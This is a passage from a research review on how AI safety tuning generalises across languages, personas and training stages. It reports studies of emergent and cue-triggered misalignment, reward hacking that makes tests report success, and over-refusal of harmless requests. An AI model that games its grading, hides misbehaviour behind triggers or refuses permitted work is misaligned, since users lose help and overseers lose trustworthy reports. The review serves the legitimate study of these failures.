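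Part of Olmo's improvement came from refusing more requests of every kind. Its refusal rate for harmless requests on the same benchmark rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, averaged over languages other than English. Apertus's rate fell from 10.3% to 6.3%, so a general increase in refusals cannot explain its improvement.

These results show that tuning can affect a model's output on inputs missing from the tuning data, though the effect could still stop at some other boundary. Lian and colleagues could again reply that a templated message lies inside the aligned region, even in Georgian, but that reply would not apply to the toxicity experiment, which used base models continuing plain text.

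### How large the gap is in current models

Tests of released models provide less direct evidence, because developers seldom disclose which languages they used for safety tuning. If a model scores the same in English and Hindi, the effects of English tuning may have carried over to Hindi, or the developer may have tuned it in both languages.

The best recent models show little or no gap between English and other languages on some tests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models in English and on a full set of four languages that includes English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. The other twelve averaged 0.03 lower on the full set than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped more, from 0.65 to 0.53, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the three other languages. Models with perfect scores here could still show a gap on harder prompts or in rarer languages.

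Open models vary more. Neuwinger and colleagues found that, on direct harmful requests, Olmo 3.1 32B's rate of harmful answers rose from zero in English to an average of 13.7% across translated versions, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. Qwen3.5 27B's rate was at most 0.5% in both. The choice of judge affects differences of this size. When a second model re-scored a sample of answers from the smaller Apertus, the gap between English and translated requests changed from 4.1 points in favour of English to 1.6 points in favour of the translations.

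*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 prompts across five other languages. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the English sample is so small that the true English rate could be almost 4%. A small automatic classifier also labeled the answers, and no native speakers checked its labels.

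Errors on harmless requests help to distinguish partial transfer from reversion. A base model seldom refuses anything, so a model that reverted to base-model behavior in an unfamiliar language should refuse fewer harmless requests there. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text on straightforward queries like those of real users, and found slightly more harmful answers and more false refusals outside high-resource languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a study of 12 South Asian languages, also found that some models refused too many harmless prompts in low-resource scripts. Both results suggest that the tuned habit of refusing carried over better than the ability to tell when to refuse.

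Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that safety verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. If this means agreement in all twelve languages at once, independent errors in about 16% of the verdicts in each language would be enough to produce it, so the low figure need not mean a near-total breakdown.

### Less harmful, or less capable?

A model may give few harmful answers in a language only because it writes that language badly. Poor ability can also raise the measured rate of harmful answers, if the model fails to recognise a harmful request or a judge counts confused text as a failure to refuse. Unkad Labs, which tests models on 100 harmful requests in Somali, warns that a low refusal rate does not always mean fluent harmful help, because some failures to refuse are unclear or low-quality text.

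Comparing a model with itself before and after tuning removes much of this problem, since its knowledge of the language should be about the same both times. Krasnodębska and colleagues checked this with a multilingual knowledge test. English-only tuning changed the 70B model's score in Lithuanian from 61.3% to 61.2%, while its rate of harmful answers in Lithuanian fell from 50.4% to 8.2%. A loss of knowledge therefore cannot explain the fall. (The test did not cover Slovenian, where transfer was weakest.)

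The problem returns if tuning improves a model's command of a language. After safety training by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo's rate of harmful answers in Amharic, one of the 44 tuning languages, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. General instruction data made up almost three quarters of the first training stage, so the model may have become better at answering in Amharic faster than it became better at refusing. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the very low starting rate, since a 7B model probably knows Amharic poorly.

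Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes statistically. They collected 1.9 million responses to 315 prompts in each of ten languages, from 61 combinations of model and sampling settings. They then fitted a formula from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

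Here σ turns log-odds into a probability. Model j has a general level of safety θ, adjusted by δ for language L. Prompt i has a difficulty β in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the remaining extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

Javanese and Swahili had the largest shares of prompts that were harder than the language as a whole would predict, at 44% and 34%, compared with 17% to 27% elsewhere. Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though it caused some extreme cases, as when "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". Because every term in the formula is estimated from safe and unsafe verdicts, a high γ does not show whether models understand a language poorly or safety transfers to it badly.

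In 22 of the 61 combinations, the model was least safe in English, contrary to the usual expectation. Sixteen of the 22 involved Grok models, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues used another model to look for replies that showed incomprehension and found them in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. After they corrected for these, English was still 6 to 9 points less safe than every low-resource language. Obvious confusion therefore does not explain the reversal, though the check could miss answers that are fluent but too vague to be harmful.

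Ability in a language and safety can also change independently. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data raised compliance with unsafe prompts up to fourfold in some pairings of training and test language, and that these changes did not follow general capability scores. Lack of ability in a language is becoming a weaker explanation for the best models. In Anthropic's *Multilingual support* documentation, the four scores listed for Swahili range from 94.0% to 99.2%, and those for Yoruba from 87.0% to 98.5%.

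The claim that safety tuning transfers less well to languages that a model represents less like English is still hard to test, because the model usually knows those languages less well too. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, finds that both the amount of pretraining text and the structural differences between languages affect transfer. To separate the effect of capability from that of representation, researchers would need to compare languages that a model handles equally well but represents differently, and score how useful each harmful answer is as well as count refusals.

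## Misbehaviour that returns when a prompt resembles earlier training

Safety tuning in English also reduces harmful answers in languages that were not in the tuning data, and unwanted changes can spread beyond the training data too. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

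Several later studies reuse eight of their questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?". A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is reasonably coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt evoked the coding tasks.

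The model's answers to these questions changed even though the training data contained nothing like them, which is further evidence against Lian and colleagues' argument for reversion. The higher rate with coding cues also fits the idea that tuning changes answers more when prompts resemble the training data.

### Lost safety training, or something new?

Training on insecure code may simply undo safety tuning, so that the base model's behaviour returns, as Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. He compared the probabilities that three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B assigned to each token of a harmful answer from Betley and colleagues' work. The instruction-tuned version assigned low probabilities. The base version and the version trained on insecure code assigned much higher ones, which were strikingly similar to each other. He reports the same pattern across datasets.

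In this comparison, the researcher supplies the harmful answer. Two models can give that answer similar probabilities but produce very different text when they generate their own answers. A base model gives some probability to a very wide range of text, so it could match the misaligned model on this answer yet rarely produce anything like it.

A referee for *Nature* made a similar objection, recorded in the *Peer Review File* for Betley and colleagues' article. The researchers replied that training on insecure code also misaligned a base model, which has no safety tuning to lose. The referee thought this test was too close to the training data because it put the questions inside a code template. Betley and colleagues answered that many of the model's harmful replies had nothing to do with code vulnerabilities. They also pointed out that models trained on insecure code, which give harmful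 answers to innocent questions, behave quite differently from models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, using data with the refusals filtered out. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance made this model about as misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the ordinary model on correct advice had no such effect. Emergent misalignment can therefore occur without refusal training for the new data to undo. The helpful-only model had still learned to be an assistant, so this result doesn't rule out damage to other parts of its tuning.

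Reinforcement learning gave a different result. When Wang and colleagues rewarded bad answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that the starting model matters more when it generates its own training answers.

### Diluting the bad examples

Developers rarely train on bad data alone. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing a few bad examples with many good ones can stop a model from giving misaligned answers on standard tests, but the model may still give them in contexts that resemble the bad examples. They call this conditional misalignment.

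In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes. 20% were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes for other dishes. They then asked the model the eight standard questions and a sea-themed version of each. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for three of the questions.

| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Sea-themed version |
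|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The rates are low, and with 100 answers per question, 1.4% is only one or two answers. A true rate of 2% could easily produce none. The separation is also less clear in GPT-4.1. The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any proportion of poisoned recipes, but an appendix reports some from GPT-4.1 when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned.

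Dubiński and colleagues found much larger effects in a second experiment, in which they mixed the insecure code with ordinary chat requests and good answers to them. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed at or below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. They then added a system message instructing the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. With this message, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when only 20% of the training data was insecure code, and to 25.0% and 43.3% when 90% was. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern.

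A simple calculation suggests why dilution has this effect. Suppose a fifth of the examples are coding tasks with bad answers and the rest are chats with good ones. A model that misbehaves at the same rate everywhere has the lowest loss when that rate is 20%, but the loss still averages 0.50 nats per example because the model cannot predict which kind of answer comes next. A model that misbehaves only on coding tasks avoids this loss. If every example were insecure code, a model that misbehaved everywhere would have the same loss as one that misbehaved only on code. Once chats are added, separating the two contexts lowers the loss, and this separation keeps the bad behaviour in the context where it was learned.

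The choice of benign data should then matter as much as its quantity. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, which made the coding format a much weaker predictor of whether the answer should be bad. On ordinary questions, mild misalignment appeared at 75% insecure code. With 5% bad data, a feature inside the model that they associate with toxic characters was already more active, although the model still scored zero on their misalignment test.

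### Correcting the model afterwards

A developer who discovers misalignment may try to remove it with further training. Wang and colleagues found that only about 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment on standard tests to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model corrected with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code.

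Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 benign chats. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding system message, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same message. Each rate comes from 2,400 answers, 800 from each of three training runs, so the difference is roughly ten misaligned answers against one. The same pattern appeared with benign data from a second source and in a repetition with DeepSeek-V3.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

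The correction was broader than the tenfold ratio suggests. If the model began at the 20% that Betley and colleagues measured on ordinary questions, the log-odds of a misaligned answer fell by about 6.4 on those questions. With coding cues, they fell by between 4 and 6, depending on which earlier coding result is used as the starting point. Most of the correction therefore carried over to the coding context, although the benign chats contained little or nothing like it. Mixing the data from the start left a much wider gap between the two contexts, as the dilution calculation would predict.

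### Prompts that excuse the behaviour

Betley and colleagues found that training on the same insecure code did not cause broad misalignment if the user in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Dubiński and colleagues retested this with seven training runs of GPT-4.1. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the user claimed to be preparing material for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the classroom framing alone does not produce the effect. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.

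Inoculation prompting deliberately aims to tie bad behaviour to a prompt used only in training. The developer adds a system message that requests or excuses the behaviour during training, then leaves it out when people use the model. If the message accounts for the behaviour, training is less likely to change how the model acts without it. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that the technique cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

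A system message can itself become a cue for misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the system message "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models then gave misaligned answers under several harmless system messages, including one that asked for a direct, honest assistant. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not.

Another experiment trained models on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used that format. Training with the message "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this, but repeating the message at test time raised the rate to close to 100%. Messages with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, as did some that shared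 only a few words with the original.

The results varied widely. One of the ten inoculated models kept the persona without any system message, and the researchers excluded it from the analysis. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the others never claimed to be Hitler, while at least one did so 90% of the time. That message also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation, so inoculation did not cause all of the message's effect. With a different inoculation message, only close paraphrases worked as cues. A developer who doesn't know about the bad training data would be unlikely to guess such cues.

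### When the model writes its own training answers

The experiments above trained models on answers that another model had written. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, which is called on-policy training. If the inoculation message already makes the model behave badly, its own bad answers are close to what it would have written anyway, so training on them should change it less than training on another model's answers.

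To test this, Dubiński and colleagues asked models to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods. They trained each model on either its own answers or another model's, and repeated the comparison with the educational framing. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions when the original message or a similar framing was present.

| Model and training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
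|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On-policy training clearly reduces misbehaviour in some models but does not reliably prevent it. The trivia message for DeepSeek and Qwen was longer than the one for GPT-4.1, so the models' results are not strictly comparable. The researchers also sorted false answers from five models into groups by the probability DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned them before training. Under the inoculation message, the misalignment rate was 0.2% after training on the most probable group, 8.7% for the fourth most probable and 7.4% for the least probable.

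Including written reasoning in the training answers also had mixed results. DeepSeek's rate fell to 3.1%, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same answers. Qwen's rate was 17.0% with reasoning, no better than before. These differences may help explain why inoculation worked well for Anthropic, whose models generated their own answers and reasoned throughout. Anthropic also tested its models without the inoculation message, so its main result provides little evidence of how they would behave if the message appeared in a prompt again.

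### Neither the base model nor the correction

Conditional misalignment is a third outcome, besides reversion and transfer. Let $P_1$ be the original safety-tuned model, $P_2$ the model after training on insecure code, and $P_3$ the model after corrective training. If the correction has no effect on a prompt x, then

$$P_3(y \mid x) = P_2(y \mid x)$$

and this need not resemble $P_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)$ at all. The model goes back to what the previous stage of training left behind. It would match the base model only if every stage had failed to affect that prompt. The two-branch formula has no place for this outcome because it describes a single round of tuning, and elasticity predicts a pull towards pretraining rather than towards an intermediate stage.

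In practice the correction has some effect, so the model ends up between $P_2$ and the behaviour the developer wanted. With mixed data, the model learns the good and bad behaviour together and has no earlier stage to return to, but the result is similar. Besides insecure code, the coding cue brings back extreme opinions and harmful advice on many subjects, neither of which the training data contained. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the model has learned different personas for different cues.

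Giordani's reading could still be right in a modified form if corrective training restores safety only in ordinary chats and the model behaves like its base version everywhere else. The base model would then have to give malicious answers inside a Python string, or when someone mentions a fishing trip, about as often as the fine-tuned model does. That seems unlikely, but nobody can check it for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 without their base models. Researchers could run the comparison on DeepSeek-V3.1, which has a public base version.

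### What turns a context into a cue

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) treat conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. In a typical training mixture, prompts about the bad-advice subject always come with bad answers, and the benign examples never mention that subject. The model can therefore predict a bad answer from the subject alone, regardless of what the user wants. Adding more benign examples of the same kind leaves the correlation intact. The remedy should be examples that pair the bad-advice subject with good answers.

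Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, plus a fifth as many benign examples. In one version, they copied benign requests, added a sentence from the bad-advice prompts in which a user described their situation, and kept the original good answers. In another version, the added sentences came from everyday chats. The total amount of benign data was the same each time. At test time, the cue was a single sentence about the user's situation, with no request.

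| Benign data and test | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no cue | 36.0% | 37.7% | 34.4% |
| None, with cue | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Generic, no cue | 1.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Generic, with cue | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with everyday sentences, with cue | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with sentences from the bad-advice prompts, with cue | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Copying benign examples without an added sentence did not help, so the improvement came from the added sentences. Everyday sentences unrelated to the bad advice produced about three quarters of the improvement. The model seems to have learned, in part, that an opening description of the user's situation should not decide how it answers, whatever the subject. The method confines the bad advice more tightly but does not remove it, since all the models still gave bad advice over 90% of the time when asked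 about the subject they had trained on.

This is good evidence for the correlation account because Mai and Kaczér changed the correlation and kept the amount of data fixed. It covers one small model, one judge and cues drawn from the same subjects as the added sentences. The rates for the untreated model with a cue are also inflated because about 40% of its answers were incoherent and were left out.

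Training on data that contains no bad behaviour can also cause misbehaviour in other contexts. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on answers that were appropriate in their original context. After training on answers that recommended choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding, the models recommended treating people differently by gender, for example at work. The rate of misaligned answers on that subject rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Training on answers about preserving and sharing research data had a similar effect on questions about users' private data, where the rate rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Results on broader safety tests hardly changed.

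Adding good answers from the affected subject reliably reduced this effect, but adding general safety data did not, even when Bakman and colleagues used four times as much of it as fine-tuning data. They traced the problem to the base model, which represented the test and training questions similarly, so fine-tuning shifted both in nearly the same direction. This fits the feature-similarity account, though here the result is unwanted. The researchers had written the test questions to resemble the training questions, so the effect was larger than a developer should expect to produce by accident. Rewording the questions reduced it, but the rate of misbehaviour stayed well above that of the original models.

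### Reward hacking in open models

All the experiments above that produced conditional misalignment used deliberately flawed data. Reward hacking, a more natural source of bad behaviour, means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grading, for instance by making a test program report success without solving the problem. In Anthropic's 2025 study, models that learned to do this in real training environments became misaligned more broadly.

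The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce that result with public models and tools. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three exploitable weaknesses. In one set-up, the prompt described the weaknesses and told the model not to use them. In the other, the models first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described the weaknesses, and the prompt didn't mention them.

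All four models learned to cheat in the first set-up, under most of the training settings. In the second, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not. Broad misalignment was much less consistent. Its average rate over six tests was 4.0% to 6.4% in the worst runs of the first set-up, and 5.7% to 12.8% for the Olmo models in the second. The 12.8% average came mostly from one test, Frame Colleague, on which the model misbehaved 65% of the time. Another run of the same model, with a different random seed, misbehaved 39% of the time on that test. On questions from Betley and colleagues, none of these runs exceeded 3.5%.

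Some of this misalignment did not come from reward hacking. The artificial documents alone raised average misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, contrary to Anthropic's finding. One comparison model, which had the same training but no way to cheat, also became slightly more misaligned. When Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation messages on the smaller Olmo model, the highest misalignment rates on two of the tests occurred in runs with such a message. They made only one run per message, so this is weak evidence against the technique.

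Reward hacking can also remain a narrow habit. In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a more varied set of coding environments, without telling them about the environments' weaknesses beforehand. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated in some new environments, mostly ones that resembled training or had an obvious score to exploit. Their scores on tests of character and broader misconduct stayed close to zero, about the same as before training. Telling GPT-OSS during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model did not change this result.

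Low scores on general tests cannot rule out misalignment that depends on cues from the training environments. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples did make both models broadly misaligned, so they were not immune to emergent misalignment. The researchers' best guess is that reinforcement learning had taught the models tricks for particular situations, and that a different training set-up might have changed their general character.

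## Tuning as the choice of a persona, and safety placed in pretraining

Fine-tuning on insecure code changed how models answered questions about money and history. Several researchers think the training had, roughly, changed who was speaking. In their view, a model learns in pretraining to continue text as many different characters, or personas, and tuning makes one of them the usual speaker. The tuned model should then answer unfamiliar prompts as that character would, even if the tuning data contained nothing similar.

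### From conditioned predictors to selected personas

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treated a base model as a predictor of text that the world might produce. A prompt conditions the predictor, which then continues the text to fit the situations where such a prompt would appear. Their RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that RLHF also produces a conditioned predictor, with the condition stored in the weights, rather than an agent that pursues reward. They considered this plausible but uncertain.

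If the hypothesis is true, a developer can try to choose a reward that selects a safe condition. If tuning instead produces an agent, the agent would keep pursuing its own objective whatever condition the developer intended. Even if the hypothesis is true, the developer would be unsure which condition training had selected, because "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same reward on every tuning prompt but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

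In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to the Assistant, their name for the character that answers in a chat. In their account, a base model has a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each tuning example gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted its response and less to the others. The result is still a distribution, which a prompt can shift further.

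In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, tuning changes only these weights. If z is a persona and T the tuning data, then

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x, T)\, P_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x, z)$$

The persona view of tuning uses the mixture formula with many components, one for each character the model could play. Tuning changes how likely each character is, and because all the Assistant's replies share the same hidden character, tuning on some replies should also change the others. Exponential reweighting alone doesn't include this assumption about generalisation.

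Suppose the base model has three hypotheses about the Assistant, and tuning consists of three refusals of harmful requests.

| Hypothesis | Weight before | Refuses a harmful request | Weight after | Answers honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 20% | 95% | 92.6% | 98% |
| Eager helper | 30% | 10% | 0.2% | 80% |
| Erratic commenter | 50% | 30% | 7.3% | 50% |

The share of honest answers rises from 69% to 94%, although no tuning example concerned honesty. If the tuned model answered these questions as its base model does, the share would still be 69%.

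### Testing the prediction

Some experiments fit this prediction well. Marks and colleagues cite a model that researchers trained to use archaic bird names. It then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, it responded in German without any examples of Pangolin doing so.

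The prediction covers only text in which the Assistant is speaking. In other text, the strict version implies that the model should behave like the base model, and it often does. When given "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued with the code of a notebook file. This seems to support Lian and colleagues, who place the boundary at the chat template.

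But the template does not mark the boundary reliably. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, inside the normal chat format, it continued with a Python script, apparently treating the conversation as part of a program. Without the template, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given a document that began as instructions for producing a biological weapon. A base model would presumably continue at least some such documents, so here safety tuning affected more than the Assistant's replies.

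A coin-flip experiment shows the same spread on a subject unrelated to refusal. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and had the model continue the user's text. In one example, where heads led to the harmless task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants, the tuned model systematically favoured the side that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

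One explanation is that the Assistant's traits leak into other text the model generates. This seems plausible, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, since nobody has said in advance which traits should leak or how far. The strict version of the theory also doesn't easily explain features that appear only in tuned models. In one study, these made up less than 1% of the features researchers identified. But in such studies they often relate to refusal, so tuning may have partly created the part of the model most relevant to safety.

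### Persona directions from early pretraining

If tuning selects existing personas, a base model should already represent their traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. At each point, they prompted the model to write as a character with each trait and as one with the opposite trait. They took the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the trait's direction. They then used this direction for activation steering and had another model score the resulting text for the trait.

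Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Traits may form even earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherently. Directions from early checkpoints still steered the fully tuned model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the direction at the end of pretraining. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero. A second model, Apertus-8B, showed a similar pattern.

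Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of only the impolite direction, while the effects of the evil and sycophantic directions weakened after DPO. Later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers caused little further change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that later training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

This claim goes further than the steering results support. Tuning starts from the base model's weights, so any account in which it makes modest changes to them predicts that the base model's directions will survive. Steering also shows only that a direction can produce a trait, not that the tuned model's ordinary replies depend on it.

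### One multiplier does not describe tuning

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how tuning changes a model's response to personas described in the prompt. These personas consisted of human attributes, such as tolerance for risk, so the results bear only indirectly on the Assistant. For each question with two possible answers, they changed one attribute and recorded the change in the log-odds of the first answer. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of base and trained models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

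If the reward depends on the question and answer but not on the persona, exponential reweighting shifts the log-odds between two answers by exactly the same amount for every persona. That amount is the difference in the answers' rewards divided by β. The gap in log-odds between any two personas therefore stays the same as in the base model, whereas a lower sampling temperature would multiply every gap by the same factor.

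Neither pattern holds. After training, the average gap size was 0.76 to 4.96 times the base level, depending on the model. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning widened the gaps in 157 of 171 attribute-task combinations, but differences between genders shrank in all three tasks. Training to follow instructions may strengthen the effect of most attributes that a prompt mentions, while examples that discourage stereotypes may weaken the effect of a few. The study did not test this explanation.

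A single multiplier is still a decent approximation. Using a separate multiplier for each combination in OLMo-3 reduced the typical error on new questions only from 1.054 to 1.010 in log-odds. The improvement was statistically reliable in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 but less certain in the other models. The pattern of multipliers also did not transfer well between pairs of models. When Zhou and colleagues took the pattern from one pair and adjusted only its overall strength for another, it predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases.

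These results rule out explaining tuning by a single reward that ignores the persona, or by a single change of scale applied to everything. They do not rule out exponential reweighting in general, because for any tuned model there is some reward that fits. But a reward that differs by attribute, task and model is little help in predicting what tuning will do to a new model.

### A safer base model as a test

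Comparing two models with different pretraining but identical tuning separates the accounts better. If tuned models revert to their base models' behavior outside the aligned region, the full difference between the base models should reappear there. If tuning exponentially reweights outputs with the same reward and penalty, it adds the same amount to both models' log-odds, so the difference persists inside the region too. If tuning overrides pretraining, the difference should vanish. On the persona view, the difference should depend on whether tuning selects the character that pretraining made safer.

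Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted well (for one model) or badly (for the other). They then gave the models two sets of questions, each question asking for a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The artificial documents covered scenarios like those in the first set but not the second. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any tuning.

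| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system message asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model chose misaligned actions 34% of the time on the first set of questions, and the model with aligned documents did so 9% of the time. The gap between them in log-odds was 2.1 before tuning and 1.7 after, though the prompts used before and after were not identical. The safety examples in the tuning data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power. So most of the difference from pretraining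 remained on a subject that tuning hardly covered.

That result is consistent with both reversion and exponential reweighting, but neither explains what happened to the model trained with misaligned documents. It made the most misaligned choices of the base models, but after tuning it made fewer than the ordinary model. Reversion would have left it the worst, and so would adding the same amount to every model's log-odds. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. In the persona formula, a clearer picture of a bad character would make each good tuning example stronger evidence against that character. This explanation is reasonable, but Tice and colleagues offered it after seeing the result, and inserting the same kind of document late in training did leave a lasting increase in misalignment.

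Timing mattered less for the aligned documents. The misalignment rate after tuning was 15.2% when they were added only in the last 1% of base training and 13.2% when they appeared throughout. The average score on seven capability tests fell by two to four percentage points. With aligned documents throughout, accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%.

The improvement also lasted through further training on harmless data, but aligned documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment. Each version had only one training run, and a choice between two written options is a limited measure of how a model would act.

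### A persona written into the training text

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, wrote the desired character into the pretraining data. Another model read part of a document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, following a written constitution of values. The researchers inserted these reflections, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents, each after a special assistant marker. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, with reflections throughout, only near the end, at both stages, or not at all. They trained a further model on data with harmful documents removed. The model with reflections throughout and the one with reflections only near the end learned from the same tokens, so comparing them isolates the effect of timing. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning.

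Models trained with reflections from the start followed the constitution best. They also did better on moral dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the tuning targeted, choosing the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Reflections added only near the end gave no such improvement. At a smaller scale (1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens), the advantage over the ordinary model was only about 2 points. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents late worked nearly as well as adding them from the start, perhaps because their documents described situations much closer to their test questions.

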